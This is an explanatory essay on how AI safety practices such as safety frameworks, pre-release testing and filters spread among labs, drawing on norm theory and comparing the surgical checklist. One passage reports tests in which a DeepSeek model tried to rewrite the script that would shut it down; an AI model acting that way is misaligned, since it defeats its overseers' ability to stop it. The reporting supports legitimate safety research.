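# How safety practices become expected norms inside AI companies

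## What does it mean for a safety practice to become an expected norm?

A safety practice is a repeatable action that an organisation takes to reduce harm, such as reading a checklist aloud before an operation or crash-testing a new car model before selling it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test new models for dangerous abilities and publish policies on what they will do if a model proves hazardous. Most of these practices began without a law requiring them. Some then spread to nearly every leading developer, while others stayed with one company or disappeared. Social scientists studied why practices spread or stall long before AI companies existed, and the main concepts come from philosophy, sociology and the study of international relations.

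The companies that matter most here are the frontier AI companies, also called labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and xAI compete with them in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The group stays small because training a frontier model costs so much. Its members hire one another's staff, read one another's publications and try to release better models first.

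### Habit, policy, norm and legal duty

Before a lab releases a new model, it may have specialists spend days or weeks testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. From outside, this testing looks much the same whatever the reason for it, but the reason affects what the lab does when circumstances change.

The staff may test out of habit. Testing catches faults that they would want to catch anyway, and they would carry on if every competitor stopped. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the clear example of brushing one's teeth, which people do whether or not they expect others to. A written policy states that the company will test, but managers can publish one and never act on it, and engineers can test for years without one. A legal duty brings formal sanctions, such as a fine, and binds a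 company even if its leaders think the tests are pointless.

On Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it only as long as they believe both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to think that others might punish or reward them. Any enforcement is informal, Bicchieri notes, and ranges from gossip to ostracism. In a company, the beliefs that matter are those of the people who decide on a release. A lab follows a norm of testing if its leaders test because they think the other labs do and would think badly of a lab that did not.

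Counting the labs that test therefore doesn't show whether a norm exists. All of them might test for their own reasons, without any norm. A norm might also exist when no lab tests, if the leaders of every lab would gladly do so if they thought the others did, because Bicchieri's definition allows for a norm that nobody currently follows. People can also avoid situations where a norm applies. Bicchieri retells an anthropologist's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would have to repay. A lab could similarly avoid a norm of testing new models by calling a new model a minor update.

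Testing also happens in private, so rival labs see a published report and infer the work behind it. Bicchieri hypothesizes that norms about private behaviour last longer than others because nobody observes the breaches, but that they can decay very quickly once the breaches become public.

Bicchieri separates norms from conventions, such as driving on the right, where nobody gains by deviating. Norms apply when people could all do better by cooperating but each has a reason to defect. Suppose two labs face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to test. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one tests, it loses time and customers and gets 0, while its rival gets 4. Whatever the other lab does, skipping the test gives a higher payoff (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two labs whose leaders care only about these payoffs both skip it and get 1 each. A norm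 changes what the players want. People who expect the others to cooperate, and believe that the others expect the same of them, may prefer cooperating to taking advantage. If they stop expecting cooperation, they return to the original game. A testing norm among competitors is therefore more fragile than a convention such as a shared file format.

### How norms emerge and spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the standard account of how norms arise, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The paper studies norms among states and suggests that a norm can be recognised by whether people who break it feel they have to justify themselves. For example, the United States explained at length why it needed to keep using land mines in South Korea, which showed that its officials recognised an emerging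 norm against mines. By the same reasoning, a lab that releases an untested model and publishes an explanation of why it didn't need testing gives better evidence of a norm than a lab that tests its model and never mentions it.

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs, who can be people or organisations, try to get others to treat a new practice as expected. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs nearly always face an older norm like this one, and they need an organisation to work from.

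If a norm's advocates persuade enough actors, it reaches a tipping point, where the remaining actors start to adopt it because enough others have. In the cascade that follows, latecomers join to gain legitimacy, to fit in with their peers, or because their leaders want to think well of themselves. The last stage is internalisation, when people take the practice for granted and stop debating it. Professional training contributes much to this stage because it teaches newcomers what a competent doctor or engineer does as a matter of course. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many norms never get this far.

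Women's suffrage is a good example of this pattern. Twenty countries adopted it in the 82 years between the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country adopted it without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Afterwards, countries did so even without a domestic campaign. Similarly, if an AI lab starts testing although nobody inside it has been pressing for tests, the tipping point has probably passed.

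Finnemore and Sikkink say that tipping rarely occurs before a third of states have adopted a norm. They cite the treaty banning land mines, which about 60 states supported in May 1997 and more than twice as many supported by December. They call this a tentative hypothesis and concede that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens or when to expect it. They add that some states matter more than others, as France and Britain did for the treaty because both produced mines. Which AI labs adopt a safety practice surely matters too, especially in a group of six, where a third is only two labs.

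### A threshold model with six labs

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), makes the idea of tipping precise by assigning each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. At that number, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks, which depend on how many others have already acted. In Granovetter's main example, a riot, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Similarly, a three-week delay for testing hurts a lab less if its competitors accept the same delay.

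Suppose each of six labs, A to F, has a threshold, which is the number of other labs that must be testing before it will test too. Lab A's threshold is 0, so it tests regardless of what the others do. Lab B's is 1, Lab C's is 2, and so on up to Lab F's, which is 5. A tests first, which leads B to test, then C, and so on until all six do.

If B waits for two labs instead of one, A still starts testing, but no other lab follows because B and C are both waiting for a second lab. The average threshold has risen only from 2.5 to about 2.7, yet the number of labs that test has dropped from six to one.

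If r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t, and G(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = G[r(t)], and the process stops when G(r) = r. In the first industry, one active lab leads to two, two lead to three, and so on up to six. In the second, no other lab follows the first, so the process stops at one.

Granovetter therefore warned against inferring motives from results. An observer of the second industry would report one conscientious lab and five indifferent ones, although four of those five have the same thresholds as before. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group whose members are all eager to act, but each has a threshold of one, so they all wait for someone else to go first. In such cases, a norm entrepreneur would only need to find one lab willing to start, or win over the one lab whose hesitation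 blocks the rest, rather than raise enthusiasm across the industry.

In Granovetter's 1978 model, nobody can leave after joining. A follow-up article in 1983 dropped that assumption, which matters a good deal for safety practices because companies can abandon them. If all six labs are testing and A stops for good, perhaps under new management, the others stop one by one, starting with the most reluctant. F needs five others to be testing and now sees four, so it stops. E needs four and then sees three, D needs three and sees two, and C needs two and sees one. B needs one and sees none, so it stops too.

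How many labs follow a departing lab depends on which one leaves. If F had left instead of A, nobody would have followed, because E needs only four others and still has them. In this line-up, when a lab leaves, every lab with a higher threshold follows and the rest stay, so losing the pioneer is the worst case. Pioneers sometimes retreat, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause development.

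The unravelling assumes that a lab needs as many others following the practice to continue as it needed to start, which may be wrong. A lab that has already hired a testing team and built its tools may well continue with fewer. Suppose each lab would stay with one fewer than it required to join. Then no other lab leaves after A does, because F needs only four others to stay and still has four. Small amounts of inertia can keep a norm in place, which is one reason to care whether a practice has also become a habit.

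Macy and Evtushenko questioned a different assumption, that people follow their thresholds exactly. They replaced the fixed rule with a probability of acting, p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group already active, both in per cent, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. A little randomness made group outcomes more predictable, because somebody would act early by chance and keep the cascade going where it would otherwise have stopped. This is less likely to happen among six labs than in a crowd. With m at 0.2, one of the values they used, a person in a crowd of 100 who needs one more participant to reach their threshold acts with a probability of 0.45 in a given round. Among six labs, one participant is about 17 percentage points of the group, so the probability falls to roughly 0.03. Macy and Evtushenko likewise found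 that the effects of chance grow with the size of the group.

### An experiment on committed minorities

Thresholds are hard to observe, and Granovetter's article contains no empirical test. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) produced tipping under controlled conditions in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Partners earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. The players saw only their own and their partner's choices and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

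The researchers then introduced confederates who consistently used a new name. Each of the five trials had one group with less than 25% confederates and one with 25% or slightly more. In the groups with the smaller minorities, on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with the larger minorities, a majority adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one trial, a single additional confederate was enough to change the outcome.

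So the jump that the theory predicts does occur among real people, but Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% figure to be universal. In their model, the critical size changes with the number of past rounds that players remember. Earlier estimates by other scholars ranged from 10% to 40%.

The experiment is weak evidence about companies, mainly because its players had nothing to gain by holding out. Every name was equally easy to type, and players were rewarded only for agreeing. In Bicchieri's terms this is a convention rather than a norm, because nobody could profit by using the old name while their partner used the new one. A lab that skips testing while its rivals test, however, can gain weeks on them. The players were also anonymous equals who met at random, whereas labs are few and unequal, and their leaders watch one another closely. The confederates kept using the new name because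 the researchers had told them to, but nothing guarantees that a lab's leaders will stick to a safety practice. Percentages are also hard to apply to such a small group, since a quarter of six labs is one and a half.

### Why organisations copy one another, and what they copy

All these models treat adoption as a single choice by a single actor. Organisations are more complicated, and they come to resemble one another for reasons that may have little to do with whether a practice works. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) named three processes that produce this resemblance. In the coercive process, an organisation conforms to satisfy someone it depends on. In the mimetic process, it imitates other organisations. In the normative process, professionals with the same training carry the same ideas of proper work between employers.

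*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes a case that shaped DiMaggio and Powell's thinking. WNET, a public television station in New York, depended on government money while the Reagan administration was cutting it, so the station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Organisations facing such uncertainty tend to copy their competitors. Consultants then advised WNET to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and the station ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

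Each process might spread model testing. A government customer could ask for test results before signing a contract. A lab whose staff don't know what adequate testing looks like could borrow the format of a rival's report. A researcher who ran the tests at one lab could move to another and set up the same programme there. Imitation should be especially strong in this field because nobody can yet say with confidence which tests would catch a dangerous model. But staff who copy a rival because they are unsure will copy what they can see, and they can see the rival's report much better than the testing behind it.

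This makes room for decoupling, which means having a policy on paper while daily work goes on as before. The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977). *Institutionalized Organizations* argues that organisations gain legitimacy and resources by adopting the offices, programmes and procedures that society regards as proper, whether or not these do any good. The procedures then get in the way of the work, but an organisation that drops them loses legitimacy, and enforcing them makes it less efficient. It usually finds it easier to keep the procedures and let daily work depart from them. Managers leave the details to professionals, keep the goals vague and avoid collecting figures that would show the gap. Hospitals, as Meyer and Rowan put it, "treat, not cure, patients." Inspection could expose the gap, so the organisation keeps it to a minimum or turns it into a ceremony. Outsiders such as accreditors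 and boards of trustees often accept credentials at face value.

Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. The people involved may act in good faith and work hard behind the scenes to get good results. Without anyone lying, a lab could have a testing policy, a capable testing team and a polished report for every model, and still give the team only four days with an unfinished version and no power to delay the launch.

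Their article offers propositions and illustrations rather than measurements, so it cannot show how common decoupling is. But they expect it to be greatest in organisations whose output is hard to evaluate. Safety testing is hard to evaluate because the absence of a disaster does not show that the tests were good. Meyer and Rowan also expect organisations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but differ greatly in what they do.

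### Three tests for a norm

It makes sense to call a safety practice an established norm in the AI industry only if it is widespread and the labs that have adopted it include those whose absence would defeat its purpose. Published documents can usually show whether a practice meets these conditions. Signs that labs are expected to follow it, such as excuses from those that don't, strengthen the case.

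Companies must also actually carry out the practice. Policies and reports are poor evidence that they do, for the reasons Meyer and Rowan give. Better evidence comes from outsiders with access to the work, from staff, and from details that are hard to produce without doing the testing, such as how long the testers had and which version of the model they examined.

The practice must also continue when it is inconvenient. A lab that tests only when its schedule has room may be acting from convenience. Signalling theory treats a company's willingness to accept delays to keep testing as information about the company, but continuing to test matters even if no outsider is watching, because a dangerous result is most likely to be inconvenient just before a launch. To judge whether a company meets this condition, researchers can look for releases that it delayed or cancelled because of its tests,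 and for releases that went ahead without them.

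## Which safety practices have AI developers adopted so far?

Since 2023 the leading American labs have adopted fairly similar safety practices. They publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which model abilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. With each major model they publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. They test for dangerous abilities before release, often with outside testers, and some filter out requests for help with biological weapons. Most promise to protect their models' weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Two have also published whistleblowing policies, which cover how staff can report concerns and how the company will protect them if they do.

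The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest public record of which developers follow which safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence for it on nine developers up to 3 June 2026. The table uses the index where possible and adds the framework that DeepSeek published in December 2026. The early adopters listed are the first prominent public cases, and other companies may have tested or filtered in private before them.

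| Practice | Early adopter | Adopters | Holdouts among the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | 6 of 9: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek. At least 13 developers worldwide | Alibaba, Mistral, Z.ai |
| System card with results on dangerous abilities | OpenAI, with GPT-4, March 2023 | 5 of 9: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai |
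| Tests for dangerous abilities | OpenAI, with GPT-4, March 2023 | 5 of 9 describe them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral; Z.ai gives one hacking score |
| Outside testing before release | OpenAI, with GPT-4, March 2023 | At least 4 of 9: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Little or no public evidence for the other five |
| Filters against biological-weapons help | OpenAI and Anthropic, spring 2025 | At least 3 of 9 report such safeguards on a flagship model: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Unclear, since a company can filter without saying so |
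| Protection of model weights | Seven companies pledged it together, July 2023 | 11 of the 12 frameworks published by 2025 promise it; actual practice is mostly secret | Naver's framework leaves it out; no promise found from Alibaba, Mistral or Z.ai |
| Published whistleblowing policy | OpenAI | 2 of 9: Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed parts; the other five have published none |

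Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every row. Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai are missing from nearly all of them.

### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea earlier that year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and METR compared the three in August 2024.

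Governments encouraged the practice at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published by March 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

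The number of companies with frameworks then stopped growing for a while. METR listed the same twelve in its December 2025 edition, so about a year and a half after Seoul, 60% of the signatories had done what they had agreed to do. Six of the other eight (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai) had published no framework, according to METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither among the twelve.

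DeepSeek published its framework on 3 December 2026, which brings the total to at least thirteen. DeepSeek was not among the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so a company did not have to sign them to publish a framework. Signing was also not enough to make a company publish one, as Mistral shows.

This record fits the theory of tipping points rather poorly. Five of the nine developers in the table had a framework by March 2025, well over the one-third share at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm might tip, but the sixth took another 21 months to adopt one. By then California required large developers to publish a framework, so one published or maintained in 2026 is weaker evidence of a norm than one from 2024.

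A count of adopters also doesn't show how their policies change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Anthropic counts as an adopter throughout, although in version 3.0 it withdrew its promise to pause development unilaterally.

### What the frameworks have in common

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated ability. In OpenAI's framework, which is typical, a model has "High" biological and chemical ability if it can give meaningful help to a novice (anyone with basic relevant training) who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also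 promises safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

METR looked for nine such elements in the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven include commitments to protect model weights. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine specify when or how often the company will test, and nine state conditions for halting a release. Eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven state that tests should bring out a model's full abilities, which matters because a model that refuses dangerous questions or lacks the right tools can look safer than it is.

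Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere's contains four. The frameworks also mostly cover the same risks. Every framework except Cohere's mentions chemical or biological weapons, and most cover cyberattacks. Fewer cover the risk of a model deceiving its developers or copying itself to other servers.

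METR recorded whether each element was present but did not grade it. Conditions for halting development appeared in seven frameworks in March 2025 and eight in December. Yet the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their promises to pause.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what level is acceptable, how it reduces them, and who has the authority to decide and to check. The team published all 780 scores, each with its reasons and quotations from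 the framework.

The median score among the twelve companies was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%. The gap between such a company and the median was widest in governance, where it would score 75% and the median was 20%. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median was zero. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

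The 54% figure combines the best of twelve companies' scores on each of 65 criteria, so it will exceed any single company's total unless one company is best at everything. It is still good evidence against a company's claim that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one competitor has already put something comparable to each of them in writing.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. But some gaps are hard to excuse that way. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet listed, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing, so it is hard to tell later whether they broke a promise.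 Several also measured risk relative to what competitors had already released. If every company does this, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

### Testing before release

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its system card described tests for dangerous abilities, including some by outsiders. A team that later became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. By June 2026, five of the nine developers in the table were describing such tests for their flagship models.

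The detail in the reports is good evidence that the companies ran the tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's tests included three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, and the company compared the model's answers with those of 12 scientists with doctorates. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test Claude Opus 4.7, and they found it strong at synthesizing published research but weak at tasks that needed a new approach.

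The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same model versions that had gone through their final round of tests. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round, but described the changes in its documentation. xAI published Grok 4.1's scores on biology, chemistry and hacking without assigning it a risk level, and reported nothing on whether the model could automate AI research.

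Outside testing is less common and harder to judge. The British and American governments' AI institutes tested GPT-5.5, as did private organisations such as SecureBio and Irregular, and the British institute used Opus 4.7 in a simulated attack on a corporate network. Google DeepMind and Meta also used external testers. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that some developers pay their testers, and that others say little about the testers' freedom to publish. Almost no company had independent experts check its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after its staff had used the model widely.

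METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a newer kind of outside assessment, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies that develop them. The participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the same four companies that use outside testers before release.

No company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship models that the Institute assessed. In such a trial, researchers give some participants access to the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do at a task related to causing harm. The trial would measure whether people can do more with the model than without it, which is the most important question about weapons. Tests that put questions to a model measure this only indirectly.

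### Filters and downloadable models

A filter is typically a separate program that reads a user's requests and the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones. Companies adopted filters against biological-weapons help largely because of their own test results. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as reaching its High level in biology. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 needed protections at least as strong as the stricter set it had already designed for such models. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological harm without safeguards and moderate or lower with them. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro remained below its threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each applied the if-then commitment in their frameworks and added safeguards, which is some of the better evidence that frameworks affect what companies do.

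Such a filter only works if the company runs the model on its own servers, because anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without the filter. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release many of their models this way, as open weights. In November 2026 the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI reported tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. These tests concerned loss of control rather than weapons, but they show how much of a model's apparent safety can come from the provider's guardrails.

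A developer that wants to publish weights can instead try to make the model itself less dangerous. Moonshot, a Beijing company, said in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Anthropic experimented with similar reductions while training Opus 4.7, which it does not offer for download.

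### The White House pledges and what nobody can see

Before the Seoul commitments, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. These included testing their models internally and externally, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on their models' abilities and risks. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

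In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether the sixteen companies had met their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched the material each company had published up to the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator this material showed it had met. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analyses.

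The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores, and companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher. The companies that joined the forum were also the largest developers and had the most to report, so the scores don't show that joining or signing early improves conduct.

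Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, or about eight of 48 possible points across three indicators and sixteen companies. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero. Some of the eleven zeros mean little, because companies such as Salesforce and Palantir mostly build on other developers' models and have few valuable weights to guard. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for asking the same of companies with such different businesses.

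A zero can also mean that a company protects its weights well and doesn't say how. Describing defences in detail may help an attacker, and the commitments required public reporting on only one of the eight subjects. The Future of Life Institute left the protection of weights out of its assessment for this reason. A low score in Wang's study therefore means the public has little reason to trust a company on that point, but the company may still have kept its promise.

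Scores can also overstate what companies do. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for commitments on paper, so a company could earn points for promising an audit that it never carries out. Meyer and Rowan's work on decoupling suggests that scores are probably least reliable for practices that are easy to write down and hard to observe. Neither study can show whether a pledge changed anything, because companies may have promised what they already did or planned to do.

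Such scoring is useful for recording what a company has said in a form that others can check later. It helps readers see whether a new version of a framework is weaker than the last, and regulators see which promises are too vague to enforce.

Whistleblowing policies show how far a company's public text and its practice can differ. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, at one point listed OpenAI as the only company with a full published policy, which OpenAI had released after media pressure. Anthropic has since published one. Meta shared details of its policy with the Future of Life Institute. The institute's reviewers thought the policy was of reasonable quality but said Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

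### Chinese and European developers

Nine of the thirteen known frameworks come from American-owned companies, including London-based Google DeepMind. South Korea, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and now China have one each. No company based in the European Union had published one by June 2026.

Chinese developers also publish few test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, and nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have tested others privately. The study counts minor variants the same as flagship models, and there is no equivalent figure for American companies, so the 3.6% figure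 probably overstates the difference between the two countries.

Part of the difference comes from how China regulates AI, since companies that answer to a regulator have less reason to publish voluntary promises. Companies in China must file their algorithms with the government, pass security assessments before offering many services to the public, and label AI-generated content. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) thought such rules gave Chinese firms a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators.

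However, these rules do not replace a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addressed the most extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. State guidance does discuss these risks. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI is starting to improve itself and may develop faster than people can foresee or control. The framework also includes a scheme for managing the risks of AI agents, but companies are not legally required to follow this guidance.

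DeepSeek's new policy goes further than anything the Institute had found from Alibaba or Z.ai. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it sorts every unreleased model into one of three tiers, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model needs only to pass a standard safety assessment. One that equals or beats it needs further analysis, safeguards and the approval of a new ethics committee of at least seven people. If a model matches the world's most capable models, DeepSeek may publish its weights only after showing in writing that the remaining risk is well below its red lines.

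Two of DeepSeek's rules deal specifically with open weights. A model that the company has approved for its own website needs separate approval before anyone can download it. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company must also test models it is considering releasing for download without the safeguards of its online service, because outsiders could run them that way.

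The policy's weakness is that its tiers depend on what competitors have released. As the best open-weight model improves, DeepSeek can publish more dangerous models under the lightest checks. A reasonable argument for this is that a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available. But Stelling and colleagues warned about this kind of relative standard, and a mistake by one developer would loosen the requirements for the others. The policy was only days old in early December 2026, so DeepSeek had not yet had to hold back a model because of it.

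Alibaba has moved towards closed models without publishing a safety framework. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that the company was withholding the weights of its flagship model, though it had released those of earlier flagships. Closed weights make filters possible, but they also bring in paying customers, so this move alone is weak evidence of concern for safety.

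Mistral, a French company, is the main European case. It signed the Seoul commitments, but by June 2026 it had published neither a framework nor any tests for dangerous abilities, even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules in the world. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A European developer could therefore share its framework only with regulators. That might satisfy the law, but it would do little to persuade other companies that having a framework is normal.

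## Why did the surgical checklist save lives in some hospitals and not in others?

Researchers can check whether staff carry out a practice their organisation has adopted more easily in surgery than in most fields, because they can watch operations. Hospitals also record patient deaths. The surgical safety checklist reached more than a hundred countries within a few years. Deaths almost halved in the first hospitals that tried it, but did not clearly change in a much larger study in Canada.

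The World Health Organization (WHO) launched the checklist in June 2008. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer in Boston, led the project. The surgical team goes through the list's 19 items aloud during three pauses. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the checklist.

At the sign-in, before the anaesthetic, a nurse and the anaesthetist confirm aloud that the patient has verified their identity, the operation, the part of the body and their consent. They also confirm that somebody has marked the site and that a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They then mention any allergies, any likely breathing problems, and whether fluids are ready in case of heavy bleeding.

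Everyone in the room takes part in the time-out, just before the first incision. They confirm that they have all introduced themselves by name and role, and they repeat the patient's name and the operation. The surgeon describes the critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthetist raises any concerns about this patient, and the nurses report on sterility and equipment. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

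At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse reads out the name of the operation, confirms that the needles, sponges and instruments are accounted for, and checks the label on any specimen. The team notes any faulty equipment and discusses what the patient will need during recovery.

Some of these items check a fact, such as the sponge count, while others prompt a conversation, such as the surgeon's account of what might go wrong. *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Singer, Berry and colleagues, 2024) quotes a surgeon on why the conversation matters. The surgeon described an anaesthetist who used to go through whole operations without speaking, behind a screen he had raised six feet off the floor. With the checklist, he had to talk to the surgeon before they began.

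### The pilot study and the Ontario mandate

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist between October 2007 and September 2008 in eight hospitals, including ones in Toronto, London, Manila and a rural district of Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the major complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

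Gawande urged hospitals to adopt the checklist without delay. By then the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had set up national programmes, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* notes that hospitals in England and Wales had until February 2010 to comply. Gawande also wrote a book, *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), and founded Lifebox, a charity for safer surgery in poorer countries. *Checking In On the Checklist*, a report by Lifebox and the research centre Ariadne Labs, later estimated that teams used the checklist in about 75% of operations worldwide. Few norm entrepreneurs have started with both the WHO's authority and a striking result in a leading medical journal.

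The evidence for the checklist was weaker than its rapid adoption suggests. The pilot had no comparison group, so any other improvement in those months would look like an effect of the checklist. Haynes and colleagues argued that background trends rarely produce such a large change in under a year. They also found the same improvement whether or not a researcher was in the room, although staff may still have tried harder because they knew about the study.

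The figures for individual hospitals suggest that complications fell for more than one reason. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic steps, including well-timed antibiotics and a sponge count. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist plausibly worked there by getting staff to take a step they had often neglected. At one hospital in a rich country, staff already took all six steps for 94% of patients and continued to do so, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication within teams might explain that drop, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held their briefings. Chance or extra effort might also explain it.

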